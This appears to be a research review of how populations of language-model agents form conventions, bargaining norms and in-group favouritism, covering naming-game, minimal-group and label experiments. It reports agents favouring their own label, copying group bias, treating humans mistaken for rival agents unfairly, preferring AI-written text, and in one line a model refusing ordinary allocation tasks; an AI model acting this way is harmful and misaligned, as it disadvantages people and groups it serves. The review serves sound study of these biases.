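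Learners that had trained where colour was informative kept choosing partners by colour, and the more informative it had been, the more they did so. Repeated contact helped somewhat, as learners that trained with eight races per session relied on colour less than those that trained with two. Only learners with a memory relied on it less in the last race than in the first. Even these learners never came close to choosing purely by how partners rowed, although the badges made that possible.

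This is a learned bias rather than a discriminatory norm. Colour did predict behaviour during training, and the two sides could not develop matching expectations because the fixed programs could not adapt to the learner.

Reinforcement learners can reach a convention when both sides adapt. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Calvano and colleagues let pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, they arrived at different prices depending on each run's history.

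### Agreeing on a name

Language-model agents can reach conventions without further training. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes experiments in which they played the naming game. Two agents each pick a name, and both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. The agents chose from ten letters of the alphabet, which each agent saw in a new random order every time. A typical population had 24 agents, paired at random. Each agent's prompt listed both letters and the resulting scores from its last five interactions, but did not mention that the agent belonged to a population.

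The researchers tested three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With every model, the agents all settled on a single letter, and with all but the oldest model they did so within about 15 rounds. Populations of 200 agents also converged, as did populations that could choose from all 26 letters. Once a population had agreed on a letter, it normally kept it, but a committed minority that always used a different letter could overturn the convention.

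Nobody loses under a naming convention, because both agents score the same whichever letter becomes the convention. But the experiment does show that language-model agents, like those of Axtell and colleagues, can settle on a common rule that nobody chose for them, even when they know only their last few partners' choices.

Some letters won far more often than others, even though they were interchangeable. Sometimes this reflected a preference that single agents already had. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, both single agents and populations overwhelmingly picked A. But populations also favoured certain letters when single agents had no detectable preference. In a game with only Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no past interactions chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. By its third interaction this had risen to 56.3%, and populations tended to settle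 on M.

The preference for M came from how agents responded when they remembered seeing both letters. After one interaction, an agent almost always played the letter its partner had just played, which is the best reply when it remembers only one partner. After two interactions, an agent might have seen each letter once. If it weighed both partners equally, as agents do in the model of Axtell and colleagues, it would then choose at random. The Llama agent usually copied its latest partner, but it did so more often when that partner had played M.

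| First interaction | Second interaction | Agent copies its latest partner |
|---|---|---|
| Played M, saw Q | Played Q, saw M | 85% (plays M) |
| Played Q, saw M | Played M, saw Q | 45% (plays Q) |
| Played Q, saw Q | Played Q, saw M | 94% (plays M) |
| Played M, saw M | Played M, saw Q | 84% (plays Q) |

The first two rows describe the same history with the letters swapped, and so do the last two. An agent that treated the letters alike would have the same percentage in both rows of each pair. Each extra M enters another agent's record and makes M a better choice for that agent too, so a small difference can spread until everyone plays M.

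### How group size changes the outcome

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) then tested how such preferences depend on the number of agents. The researchers used two words at a time, so an agent that remembers up to five interactions can have 1,365 possible records. For each record, they measured how likely a model was to choose either word. They simulated agents that chose words with these probabilities, which let them study populations too large to run with real models. The simulations closely matched experiments with the models themselves.

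The study covered eleven pairs of words and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B. In populations of 24 GPT-4o or Llama agents, interaction strengthened an existing preference for "Mexican" over "American". It also created a preference for "African" over "White" where single agents had none, and reversed a preference for "straight" over "gay". Single agents of all four models showed almost no preference between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi populations tended to settle on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama populations on "his".

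Larger populations were more predictable. With GPT-4o, 60% of three-agent populations settled on "African" over "White". The share rose to 72% with ten agents, 98% with 100 and practically 100% with 1,000. Llama's preference for "straight" switched to "gay" only in groups of at least six. The outcome became certain at a population size of between two and about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words.

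Chance has less effect on which convention a population adopts when the population is large. If ten agents each pick one of two words at random, the share that picks a given word typically differs from half by about 16 percentage points. With 1,000 agents, the difference is typically less than two points. A few chance matches early on can therefore lead a small population to settle on either word. In a large population, these chance differences average out, and a slight but consistent tendency among the agents to favor one word decides the outcome.

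Flint and colleagues describe a very large population with the equation

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

where *x*ₖ is the share of agents with record *k*, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with record *i* will have record *k* after meeting an agent with record *j*. The equation has no random term, so populations that start alike also end alike. All agents start with an empty record, so every large population of the same model reaches the same result. For some pairs of words, either word would be a stable convention once everyone used it, but a large population starting from empty records can reach only one of them. A few populations reached neither. Large groups of Llama agents often failed to agree on "old" or "young", for example.

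In the simulated bargaining models, the same averaging pushed larger populations toward equal division, because agents with balanced expectations ask for half. So a larger population is fairer only if its agents' usual first responses lead toward the fair outcome.

These results also make it harder to use repeated runs to tell a discriminatory norm from a learned bias. The direction of a discriminatory norm should vary between runs, but Flint and colleagues found that large populations can reach the same result every time even though a single agent with an empty record shows no preference. If the same holds for bargaining, a small difference in how a model responds to records containing the words "Blue" and "Orange" could disadvantage the same platform in every large market of agents that use that model.

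Researchers could check for this by swapping the two names, since the disadvantage should then move with the name. They could also detect the tendency before putting many agents together, because the simulations used only the responses of single models, which must therefore already contain the bias. However, a test with an empty record misses it.

Anagnou and Salge do not count a convention as a norm if every similar population ends up with it, because they think norms must be partly arbitrary. It is still a convention in the sense used here.

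### Roles and authority among language-model agents

In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for ranks, which conventions about words do not create, in a simulated rural society of 18 agents over 30 rounds. In each round, the agents formed communities, proposed how to divide the work, chose their own tasks and received a share of what their community produced. Authority, measured by how often others adopted an agent's proposals, became unequal and stayed that way.

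However, the agents differed from the start. Twelve belonged to two clans of six, and the other six had no family. Even in the condition where all the agents had the same skills, their family ties differed. These differences suited the study, which tested whether a pattern of obligations weakening with social distance, which the sociologist Fei Xiaotong described in rural China, could arise without specifically Chinese rules.

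Clan membership did not clearly determine authority either. The agents with the most authority were mainly those that made the most proposals. In one analysis, agents that identified more strongly with others gained more authority if they belonged to a clan. Ji and colleagues compared three models and found that this effect was weak in GPT-4o-mini and not statistically significant in DeepSeek-V3 or Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

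Much of the social structure also depended on modules the researchers had added to make agents assess emotions, judge one another morally and track relationships. Without these modules, average authority fell by 39% with Gemini and by 70% with both DeepSeek and GPT. The paper gives identical figures for DeepSeek and GPT on all four numerical measures in this comparison, so the two results may not be independent.

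Its "lock-in score" of about 0.97 measures how closely agents' skills match their preferences, not how long an arrangement lasts, so it does not show that the roles were hard to leave. The study also cannot show a discriminatory norm like the one in the division game, because a fixed formula distributed the goods and no agent could bargain for a larger share.

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, gave 50 agents different personas but no goals, and let them contact one another on three simulated social platforms. In each of ten runs of the same world, the agents first contacted many others and then narrowed their contacts to a few lasting partners. Some of the same pairs formed in several runs, more often than chance or the agents' general sociability would explain, although this held only for the main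 combination of model and personas. The study did not show that any agents ranked above others.

The study found that an agent's accumulated memory shapes its behaviour about as much as its persona does. When the researchers gave an agent another agent's memory, its behaviour moved about 60% of the way toward the other agent's. Swapping personas had a slightly smaller effect. A role could therefore pass from one agent to its replacement through memory. A new Orange purchasing agent that inherits its predecessor's memory might ask for 30 from its first deal.

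### When the model recognises the game

Language models are trained on text that describes many of the experiments researchers run on them. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argued that the naming-game results could come from this training. When they showed a model the prompt, it identified a coordination game, recommended repeating any successful choice and predicted rapid convergence. They also argued that convergence was trivial because agents kept using the name that had last worked.

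Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models had described a game between two players. In a population, different pairs would first succeed with different names, and if every agent then refused to change, the population would never agree. An agent that knows such games converge still can't tell which name will win. In some Llama 3.1 populations, the agents abandoned an established convention for another without outside pressure.

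The reply gives good reasons to think that interaction determines which name the agents settle on. It is less conclusive about whether they would converge as easily if their training data had not covered coordination games.

Prior knowledge is a bigger problem for bargaining experiments. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that it may prevent useful tests with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. When they informally asked models about this game in early 2024, most models' answers cited the published literature as the reason for their choices. The division game also has a familiar solution, the equal split. Agents that recognise the game might therefore behave more fairly in an experiment than in a market, where their prompts would describe software licences and budgets.

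*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, September 2026 version), an audit of 576 simulations from 350 papers, suggests that models often recognize the purpose of an experiment. Given only the agents' instructions, six recent models correctly identified the purpose in 65% of cases. An earlier pilot with older models and fewer papers had found 51%. None of the studies of bargaining over a division met the audit's standard for keeping agents unaware of the purpose.

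The audit also found that about half of the prompts imposed constraints that determined the outcome in advance, and that 91% of the studies violated at least one of the audit's six principles. When the researchers repeated five experiments under stricter conditions, the reported effects often disappeared or reversed.

The audit concerns claims about human society, so some of its criteria matter less for claims about AI agents. For example, one criterion counts against simulations in which all agents are copies of one model, but a real market of purchasing agents might be like that. Whether agents recognise the situation also matters less if agents in the real market would recognise it too. But a prompt that dictates the result undermines a claim about AI agents as much as one about people.

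### Who supplies the stakes

Anagnou and Salge object instead that the researchers in the naming game set the payoffs and told the agents to maximise their points. Formal models already predict that such payoffs lead to conventions, so the experiment shows that language-model agents can sustain a convention, but not which ones they would form without a score. Their example is a procurement agent that is told to "get a good deal" but also tries to help the supplier's agent. How it balances the two depends on its instructions and training, so no payoff table can predict its behaviour.

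This objection is weaker when owners judge their agents by how much money the agents save, because that gives the agents a score. But training could still affect the outcome. An Orange agent might accept 30 because it expects Blue agents to insist on 70, or because its training has made it agreeable.

To separate these explanations, researchers could pair the Orange agent with partners that accept any demand up to half. An agent that accepted 30 because of its expectations should learn to ask for more if it sometimes tries a higher demand, while an agreeable agent might not. This adapts a test that Anagnou and Salge propose, in which researchers remove the agents' power to reward or punish one another and see whether the pattern disappears.

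Researchers can also ask agents what they expect, as Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) did in *Behavior is Not Enough*. Twelve agents repeatedly chose how much of their 10 units to put into a shared pot. After each round, they privately reported what others typically contributed and what people ought to contribute. Their answers became more alike over 20 rounds. The answers also went into the agents' later prompts, and this alone raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 units, depending on the model. A bargaining experiment would therefore need some runs without such questions.

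Even the layout of a prompt can change how often agents cooperate. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play a repeated game in which they could cooperate or defect, with the same persona written as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. The largest shift in GPT-5.2's cooperation rate was 76 percentage points, but the same format change moved another model's rate by only one point. An experiment with one prompt and one model is therefore weak evidence about a market in which every company writes its own prompts.

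Researchers could run the missing experiment by changing the naming game so that agents choose among 30, 50 and 70 instead of letters, and see their partner's invented tag as well as the tags of past partners. The naming game usually has 24 agents that remember five interactions. This is close to the setup in which Poza and colleagues saw divisions emerge, though rarely, among 20 simple agents that remembered five demands for each tag. The experiment would need many runs at several population sizes, with the tag names swapped in some runs. It would also need prompts that describe a purchase instead of a game.

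## What group labels do to language-model agents

In several 2026 experiments, researchers gave language-model agents invented group labels and recorded whom the agents treated well. The agents could compliment one another, vote or share out points, but they could not bargain, so these experiments measure in-group favouritism rather than a discriminatory norm. Most of them adapt the minimal-group task from psychology. As *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) describes it, an experimenter randomly assigns people to groups and asks them to divide resources between two others. People often give more to the member of their own group, even though the groups are meaningless.

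### Trust between two invented groups

*Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, May 2026) reports simulations of 20 agents, ten labelled Kappa and ten labelled Tilon. In each of 500 turns, the program picked one agent and a random partner, and the agent chose how to act toward that partner. The agent's trust in the partner was a number between 0 and 1 that started at 0.5 and was updated according to the agent's choice. A compliment added 0.15, cooperation 0.20 and an offer of alliance 0.10, while gossip subtracted 0.05 and criticism 0.15. A neutral reply changed nothing. Every prompt listed the agent's current trust in all 19 others.

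Lee tested six small open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters each, under three conditions. Agents could not see their partners' labels in the first condition but could in the second and third. The third also made cooperation scarce by limiting each agent to two acts of cooperation or alliance in every ten of its turns. Each model ran 20 times in each condition, with different random seeds. The table shows agents' average trust in their own group minus their average trust in the other group.

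| Model | Labels hidden | Labels visible | Labels visible, cooperation scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | −0.003 | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| Falcon 3 10B | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | −0.003 | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.002 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.006 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.005 | 0.014 | 0.000 |

All six models showed more trust in their own group when labels were visible, by between 0.014 and 0.100, and none showed a bias when labels were hidden. Even the largest gap is smaller than the effect of a single compliment. Scarcity did not make the bias worse, although a well-known theory in social psychology predicts that competition for resources makes groups more hostile. This may be partly because the program turned any cooperation beyond a set limit into a neutral reply, regardless of the partner's group.

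When Lee removed the labels from the list of trust scores and left only two mentions of them per turn, the models kept between 34% and 80% of the bias. In another version, Lee told the agents in the prompt that the groups were competing, and four of the six models showed a smaller gap than before. Some models referred to a rivalry that was not in the prompt. In a repeat of the experiment that recorded the agents' reasons, for example, one Qwen3 agent justified a neutral reply with "Since we are from rival groups".

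The bias appeared in who received each action, so counting actions alone would have missed it. None of the models criticised or gossiped more when the labels became visible, and no action's share of Llama's total changed by more than 0.6 percentage points. But when cooperation was scarce, for example, Llama complimented partners from its own group 96% of the time and partners from the other group 91% of the time, a gap that its overall rate of about 93% does not show. With labels visible and no limit on cooperation, Qwen3 gave neutral replies to the other group 30 percentage points more often than to its own.

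The fixed rules for updating trust amplify these differences, because a compliment raises trust on both sides and a neutral reply doesn't raise it at all. Twenty agents form 190 possible pairs, so each pair meets about 2.6 times on average in 500 turns. Qwen3's actions toward its own group added 0.054 more trust on average than its actions toward the other group. Over 2.6 meetings, that comes to about 0.14, somewhat more than the gap Lee observed. Lee also ran a simulation without language models and estimated that each extra percentage point of compliments toward one's own group adds about 0.012 to the gap. Applying the same arithmetic to the stated rules gives about a third of that.

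The size of the trust gap reflects the scoring rules as much as the models. Lee notes that the gap was still growing after 500 turns and expects it to be larger in longer deployments. But under these rules it should eventually shrink. Trust cannot rise above 1 and hardly ever falls as long as gossip and criticism stay rare, so agents would in time come to trust both groups completely. The difference in how the models acted, which appeared in all six, is the more reliable finding.

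### Labels in group decisions

Newer open models also respond to labels. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested groups of 9 to 25 agents built on up to five model families, such as Gemma and Qwen. The agents had to elect a leader in one game and agree on whom to remove in the other. They succeeded or failed as a group, and no agent gained anything by supporting its own model family.

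The agents split into factions by model family in all 24 experiments where family labels were visible, and in none of the 12 where they weren't. The factions followed the labels even when the researchers had shuffled them, so that an agent labelled Gemma was actually another model. Factions also formed when the labels were neutral colours. Groups with labels took about 30% more rounds to decide, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. Since the whole group fails together, every faction is worse off.

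Labels also affect whose mistakes a model repeats. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) asked 12 open models questions after showing them the same wrong answer from seven other participants. Without labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The rate rose to 16.4% when the model and the seven others were all labelled "Group Blue", and fell to 4.2% when the others were labelled "Group Green" instead. The models did not discount wrong answers from humans in the same way.

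Adding one participant who gave the right answer did not reliably help. Averaged over three kinds of grouping, the models followed their own group's wrong answer 16.7% of the time when it was unanimous and 21.4% of the time when a member of the other group contradicted it. Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of these effects. With reasoning, the rates for the colour groups were 8.0% and 4.8%, against 6.7% without labels. Soffer and colleagues warn that companies may send many requests to cheaper models that do not reason, in which the effect remains strong.

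### When giving has a cost

An agent in these experiments gave up nothing by favouring its own group. A second paper by Lee, *Toward a social psychology of AI*, reports human-like favouritism in the minimal-group task, but there too the agents made a single allocation that cost them nothing. That is the account in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026), which appeared in October and tested how much of the label's effect survives when generosity has a price. (Some models avoid the task altogether. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120B refused about 24% of allocations in one version and otherwise showed modest favouritism.)

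Chen used fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. A typical society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. Each agent kept a log of what it gave and received and which groups were involved. Afterwards, it made a series of test decisions, each with no memory of the previous ones.

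The experiment had two versions. In the costless version, an agent had to give away all ten points. In the costly version it could keep some, so every point it gave was a point it lost. Favouritism is the number of points an agent gives to the member of its own group minus the number it gives to the other candidate, so a split of 8 and 2 counts as 6. Chen then separated two effects:

- The label effect is the favouritism that appears when an agent without any history sees the group labels, compared with when it does not.
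- The history effect is the further favouritism that appears when the agent can also see the log of earlier rounds.

| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly | History effect, costless | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
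| o3 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

When giving cost nothing, the label alone usually produced so much favouritism that history could add little. When giving had a cost, the label's effect shrank in every model where it had been large, and history became the main source of favouritism. History added between about 3.5 and 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. Its effect grew with the number of rounds, although GPT-5.6 Terra was already near its ceiling after two. It also extended to newcomers who had a group label but had never interacted with anyone.

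Part of the label effect comes from the wording of the task in which the model could not keep points. When the prompt included "you receive nothing either way", GPT-4.1 mini gave all ten points to one side in more than half of its allocations. That share fell to a quarter without the sentence, and to zero when the model had the option to keep points.

These figures somewhat understate how much the label matters, because an agent that keeps more points has fewer left to give to either group. In the wording test, GPT-4.1 mini kept about four points, and the label effect was about 2.6. If it treated the groups alike without labels, it was giving about 72% of the remaining six points to its own group. The share was about 81% in the version where giving points took nothing from the agent. Having to give up its own points therefore greatly reduced how many points the other group lost, but changed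 the agent's preference between the groups much less. The history effect, by contrast, is overstated. Agents that could see a history kept at most 2.8 points, compared with between 3.4 and 8.7 without one, so they had more to give to their own side.

### The alias control

Favouritism often persisted when Chen hid the labels in the test but left the history in place. The agents may have become attached to their group, or they may simply have recognised the candidates, because their logs still listed each named participant's group.

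Chen therefore gave the two candidates new names and left everything else unchanged. With the labels hidden, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models and from 6.58 to 0.11 on Claude Haiku 4.5. The new names made almost no difference on most models when the labels were visible. An agent thus needs either a label or a familiar name to identify which candidate to favour.

Chen presents this as a correction to earlier work, including Lee's, that found a bias standard audits miss. It does not undermine Lee's main result, because Lee's agents showed no bias when labels were hidden, and the audit that missed their bias counted actions without recording who received them.

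### Agents copy what they have seen

To find out what in the history caused the favouritism, Chen replaced the real logs with invented ones. In the polarised history, each group favoured itself. In the egalitarian history, everyone split the points evenly. In the reversed history, the agent's own group favoured the other group. A fourth history was polarised overall, but the candidate from the agent's own group had always been stingy toward the agent, and the candidate from the other group had always been generous. The table shows favouritism toward the agent's own group in the costly version, with labels hidden. A negative number means the agent favoured the other group.

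| Model | Polarised | Egalitarian | Reversed | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.2 | 1.2 | −8.1 | −5.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
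| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

All fifteen OpenAI models favoured the other group after the reversed history. This is strong evidence against a fixed preference for their own group. It also answers the objection that the models were reproducing minimal-group results from their training data, since those results would lead them to favour their own group. When the group's behaviour conflicted with an individual's record, eleven of the OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider, and the four smallest favoured their own group.

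In live play, GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions, but after a polarised history it favoured its own group by 5.6 points. Live play did not reveal this favouritism because Astra opened every game with an even split and so never encountered a polarised history. When Chen showed it only its own past allocations from the polarised history, its favouritism was 0.2 points, compared with 5.0 when Chen showed it only others' allocations. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved much like Astra. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, copied generosity toward the other group but showed very little favouritism toward its own, even after other members had favoured the group.

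Chen concludes that agents conform to the group behaviour they have observed, expect it from strangers with the same label, and set it aside when they know enough about an individual. If that is right, testing Astra among copies of itself is a poor guide to how it would behave in a market with other models. A few agents that favoured their own platform could lead the others to do the same. Chen did not test such mixed societies, but the result when agents had only other agents' behaviour to go on suggests this could happen.

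The label still matters in this account because agents can only copy favouritism that somebody has already shown, and at first only the label distinguishes the groups. A label effect of two points in the first round would be enough to give later rounds a pattern to follow.

Copying also differs from the way agents learn in the bargaining models. An agent that cared only about its own score would have kept all ten points in the costly test, whatever it had seen, but the agents with a history gave most of theirs away. Unlike the conventions in the division game, this favouritism could therefore last without benefiting the agents that follow it, but it might also give way to self-interest in agents whose owners reward them for profit.

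Chen's results also have more specific limits. Most tests used eight societies per model, and fifteen of the eighteen models came from one company. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose eliminated the history effect in GPT-4.1 mini, reducing it from 3.8 to −0.1. The effect in that model also weakened in larger societies, from about 6 points with two agents per group to 3.5 with nine. Chen makes the strong claim about history only for nine more capable models, which showed the effect under all four prompt wordings.

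### Betrayal and scandal

If agents follow what their group does, how the group responds to wrongdoing should matter more than what the wrongdoer does. Chen tested this by adding five invented rounds in which two members of an agent's own group targeted it and the rest went along. On 12 of the 15 OpenAI models, the targeted agents then gave much less even to group members who had taken no part. They mostly kept the points rather than giving them to the other group.

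Chen then tried three remedies: an apology, the return of the points, and a public reprimand of the offenders by the rest of the group. All three helped, but the reprimand worked best on 14 of 15 models. With GPT-5.6 Terra, victims favoured their own group by 2.3 points fifteen rounds later if nobody did anything, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after repayment and 9.3 after a reprimand. The victims still gave the offenders almost nothing.

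A single member's conduct barely changed how agents treated the whole group. When an agent learned that a member of its own group had cheated, it usually gave the cheater nothing, but its favouritism toward the other members moved by less than one point on 14 of 15 models. Agents also did not become more generous to a group when one member won a prize and shared it, although Chen had expected them to. Repeated behaviour seems to establish a norm for these agents, while a single act seems to affect only the individual's reputation.

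Agents' statements about loyalty poorly predicted their behavior. When another group persecuted them and a neutral third group existed, no GPT-4.1 or GPT-6 Astra agents said they would leave their own group. But when they could leave by giving up three of their ten points, all of them did, and most joined the neutral group.

### From favouritism to hierarchy

Two groups that favour their own members equally do not necessarily form a hierarchy. In Lee's simulations with Falcon, visible labels lowered trust between Kappa and Tilon agents from about 0.67 to 0.62, by the same amount in both directions. Each agent had nine possible partners in its own group and ten in the other, so neither group came out ahead.

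*Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), presents a theoretical model in which the bias is also symmetric between groups. The agents exchange yes-or-no opinions and learn whom to trust. A biased agent reacts to a message from its own group as if it agreed with the message more than it does, and to one from the other group as if it agreed less. If enough agents have a strong enough bias, the population splits along the group labels into two opposed camps. Neither camp ranks above the other, because the bias is equally strong in both groups.

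When two groups of different sizes favour their own members equally, agents in the larger group can still gain more. Suppose 18 Blue agents and two Orange agents meet at random, and every meeting within a group gives each participant a bonus *b*, perhaps because agents on the same platform complete more deals. A Blue agent has 17 Blue agents among its 19 possible partners, so its average bonus is 17*b*/19 per meeting. An Orange agent has only one possible Orange partner, so its average bonus is *b*/19. Blue agents therefore get 16*b*/19 more per meeting, or about $4.20 if the bonus is $5.

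In general, the lead is *b* times the difference in group sizes, divided by the number of possible partners. The table compares this with the lead under a discriminatory norm, where members of different groups split 70/30 and members of the same group split evenly.

| Group sizes | Lead from a bonus of 10 within each group | Lead from a 70/30 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | None | 21.1 for the favoured group |
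| 15 and 5 | 5.3 for the larger group | 21.1 for the favoured group |
| 18 and 2 | 8.4 for the larger group | 21.1 for the favoured group |

Favouritism here can only help the larger group, and the advantage disappears when the groups are the same size. A discriminatory norm can also favour the smaller group. The same calculation applies to trust. If Qwen3's bias of 0.100 held among 18 Blue agents and two Orange ones, the average Blue agent would receive 0.084 more trust than the average Orange agent. With OLMo's bias of 0.014, the difference would be 0.012.

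Favouritism could also lead to a discriminatory norm against a minority, as equal suspicion on both sides did in O'Connor's bargaining simulations.

But all this depends on how agents meet. In Chen's game, every agent divides its points between one member of each group, so each member of a smaller group is a possible recipient more often. Suppose groups of three and nine both favour themselves by *f* points. Members of the small group then receive an average of 20 − *f* points per round, and members of the large group receive (20 + *f*)/3. If *f* is 5, these averages are 15 and about 8. The minority stays ahead until favouritism is total. Chen ran groups of three and nine with GPT-4.1 mini and found a stronger history effect among minority members (5.8 points, compared with 4.3), which by this arithmetic would help the minority further. A marketplace that guaranteed each platform a place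 on every shortlist would work in a similar way.

When one group favours itself more strongly than another does, it also gains resources that the other group loses. If two equally large groups play Chen's game and Orange agents favour their own group by two points more than Blue agents do, the Orange group gains one point per agent in each round and the Blue group loses the same amount.

Chen's experiment on wealth suggests that agents favouring their own group can reduce inequality. Three groups of four agents started with about 100, 50 and almost no points each, and every agent could see the others' wealth. Poorer agents favoured their own group more than richer agents did. With GPT-4.1, favouritism was 5.5 points among the poor and 1.2 among the rich. Over ten rounds, the poorest group gained more than the richest with 11 of the 15 models.

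This is evidence against the assumption that favouritism always adds to an existing lead. It is weaker evidence about markets, because the agents in those ten rounds were giving away points they could not keep, and no rich agent could use its wealth to demand better terms. When Chen hid the agents' wealth from one another, the redistribution disappeared and favouritism increased.

The agents rarely chose to leave a poor group. Chen made them 2,304 offers of a free move to any other group, with their wealth intact. On eight of the 15 models no agent accepted, and on six others at most 10% did. The agents that stayed usually explained that members of their group had returned their support. An invitation from the richest other group persuaded nearly all GPT-4o agents to move, but almost none of the agents built on the more capable GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 Terra. In the simple model of changeable tags,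 every disadvantaged agent switches when switching is free. These agents rarely did, but a move might have gained them little at first, since on 11 of the 15 models an agent dividing points between an established member of its group and a newcomer gave about nine to the established member and one to the newcomer.

Both this kind of loyalty and copying could keep an existing hierarchy in place. After the reversed history, GPT-5.6 Terra agents gave the other group nine points more than their own because they had seen their own group do so. If agents in both groups had seen their own group favour Blue, copying would lead them all to keep Blue ahead, even if the groups were equal in size. Orange agents like Claude Opus 5.5 would be especially vulnerable, since they copy generosity toward the other group much more readily than favouritism toward their own. Chen tested only single decisions after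 an invented history, so the results do not show whether such a hierarchy would last.

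## When the disadvantaged group is human

People who deal with AI agents could end up with the smaller share in two ways. Agents could use "human" as a tag and treat people as a separate group. Or agents could bargain on people's behalf, and some clients could do worse because of their gender, race or income. Experiments have tested parts of both, but none of those described below let people and agents bargain repeatedly until a norm formed, so applying the bargaining models to people is an inference.

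### Agents that see people as another group

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang and colleagues had 64 agents divide points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. Column 7 treated both recipients equally, and lower columns gave more to the agent's own group at the other group's expense. The three families of tables differed in how much the other group lost for each point the agent's own group gained: about two points in the first, one in the second and half a point in the third.

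In one condition, the agents formed two equal groups. In another, all 64 agents were in one group, and the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human. In a third, the researchers also planted a false belief in the agents that the other group was not really human. The table shows the average column the agents chose when dividing points between the groups.

| Other group's loss per point gained | Other group is agents | Other group is described as human | Agents falsely believe it is not human |
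|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 | 4.67 | 6.73 | 6.02 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 6.72 | 2.88 |
| About 0.5 | 2.84 | 6.95 | 2.22 |

When both recipients came from the same group, the averages stayed close to 7. In the one-for-one tables, an average of 4.17 corresponds to about 15 points for the agent's own group and 9 for the other, instead of 12 each. The agents' bias toward their own group disappeared when they thought the other group was human.

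Wang and colleagues think the models have learned a norm of treating people fairly, which applies only when an agent believes it is dealing with a person. They conclude that the bias can return when an agent doubts that it is. Their evidence comes from planted beliefs, so it shows that someone could manipulate such beliefs, but not how much ordinary doubt would bring the bias back. A simple check on claims about identity removed most of the effect.

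The recipients were simulated and the agents could not bargain, so the experiment measures favouritism rather than a discriminatory norm. The agents that believed they were dealing with people treated them fairly, so the experiment also doesn't show a bias against people as such. A person would lose out by being mistaken for an agent from a rival group, which could easily happen in a market where everyone communicates by text.

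### A preference for AI-written text

Agents can also disadvantage people without knowing who is human. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five language models choose between two products, scientific papers or films. Both options were the same item, described once by a person and once by a language model. The AI-written text might have been better, so the researchers also asked human assistants to choose, without telling them who had written each description. The table shows how often the models and the human assistants chose the item with the AI-written description.

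| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

Laurito and colleagues count the models' preference for AI-written text as bias only to the extent that it exceeds people's. By that measure, the bias is large for products, much smaller for papers, and absent for films when GPT-3.5 wrote the text. The human baseline is rough because it comes from 13 assistants, with only six for each kind of item.

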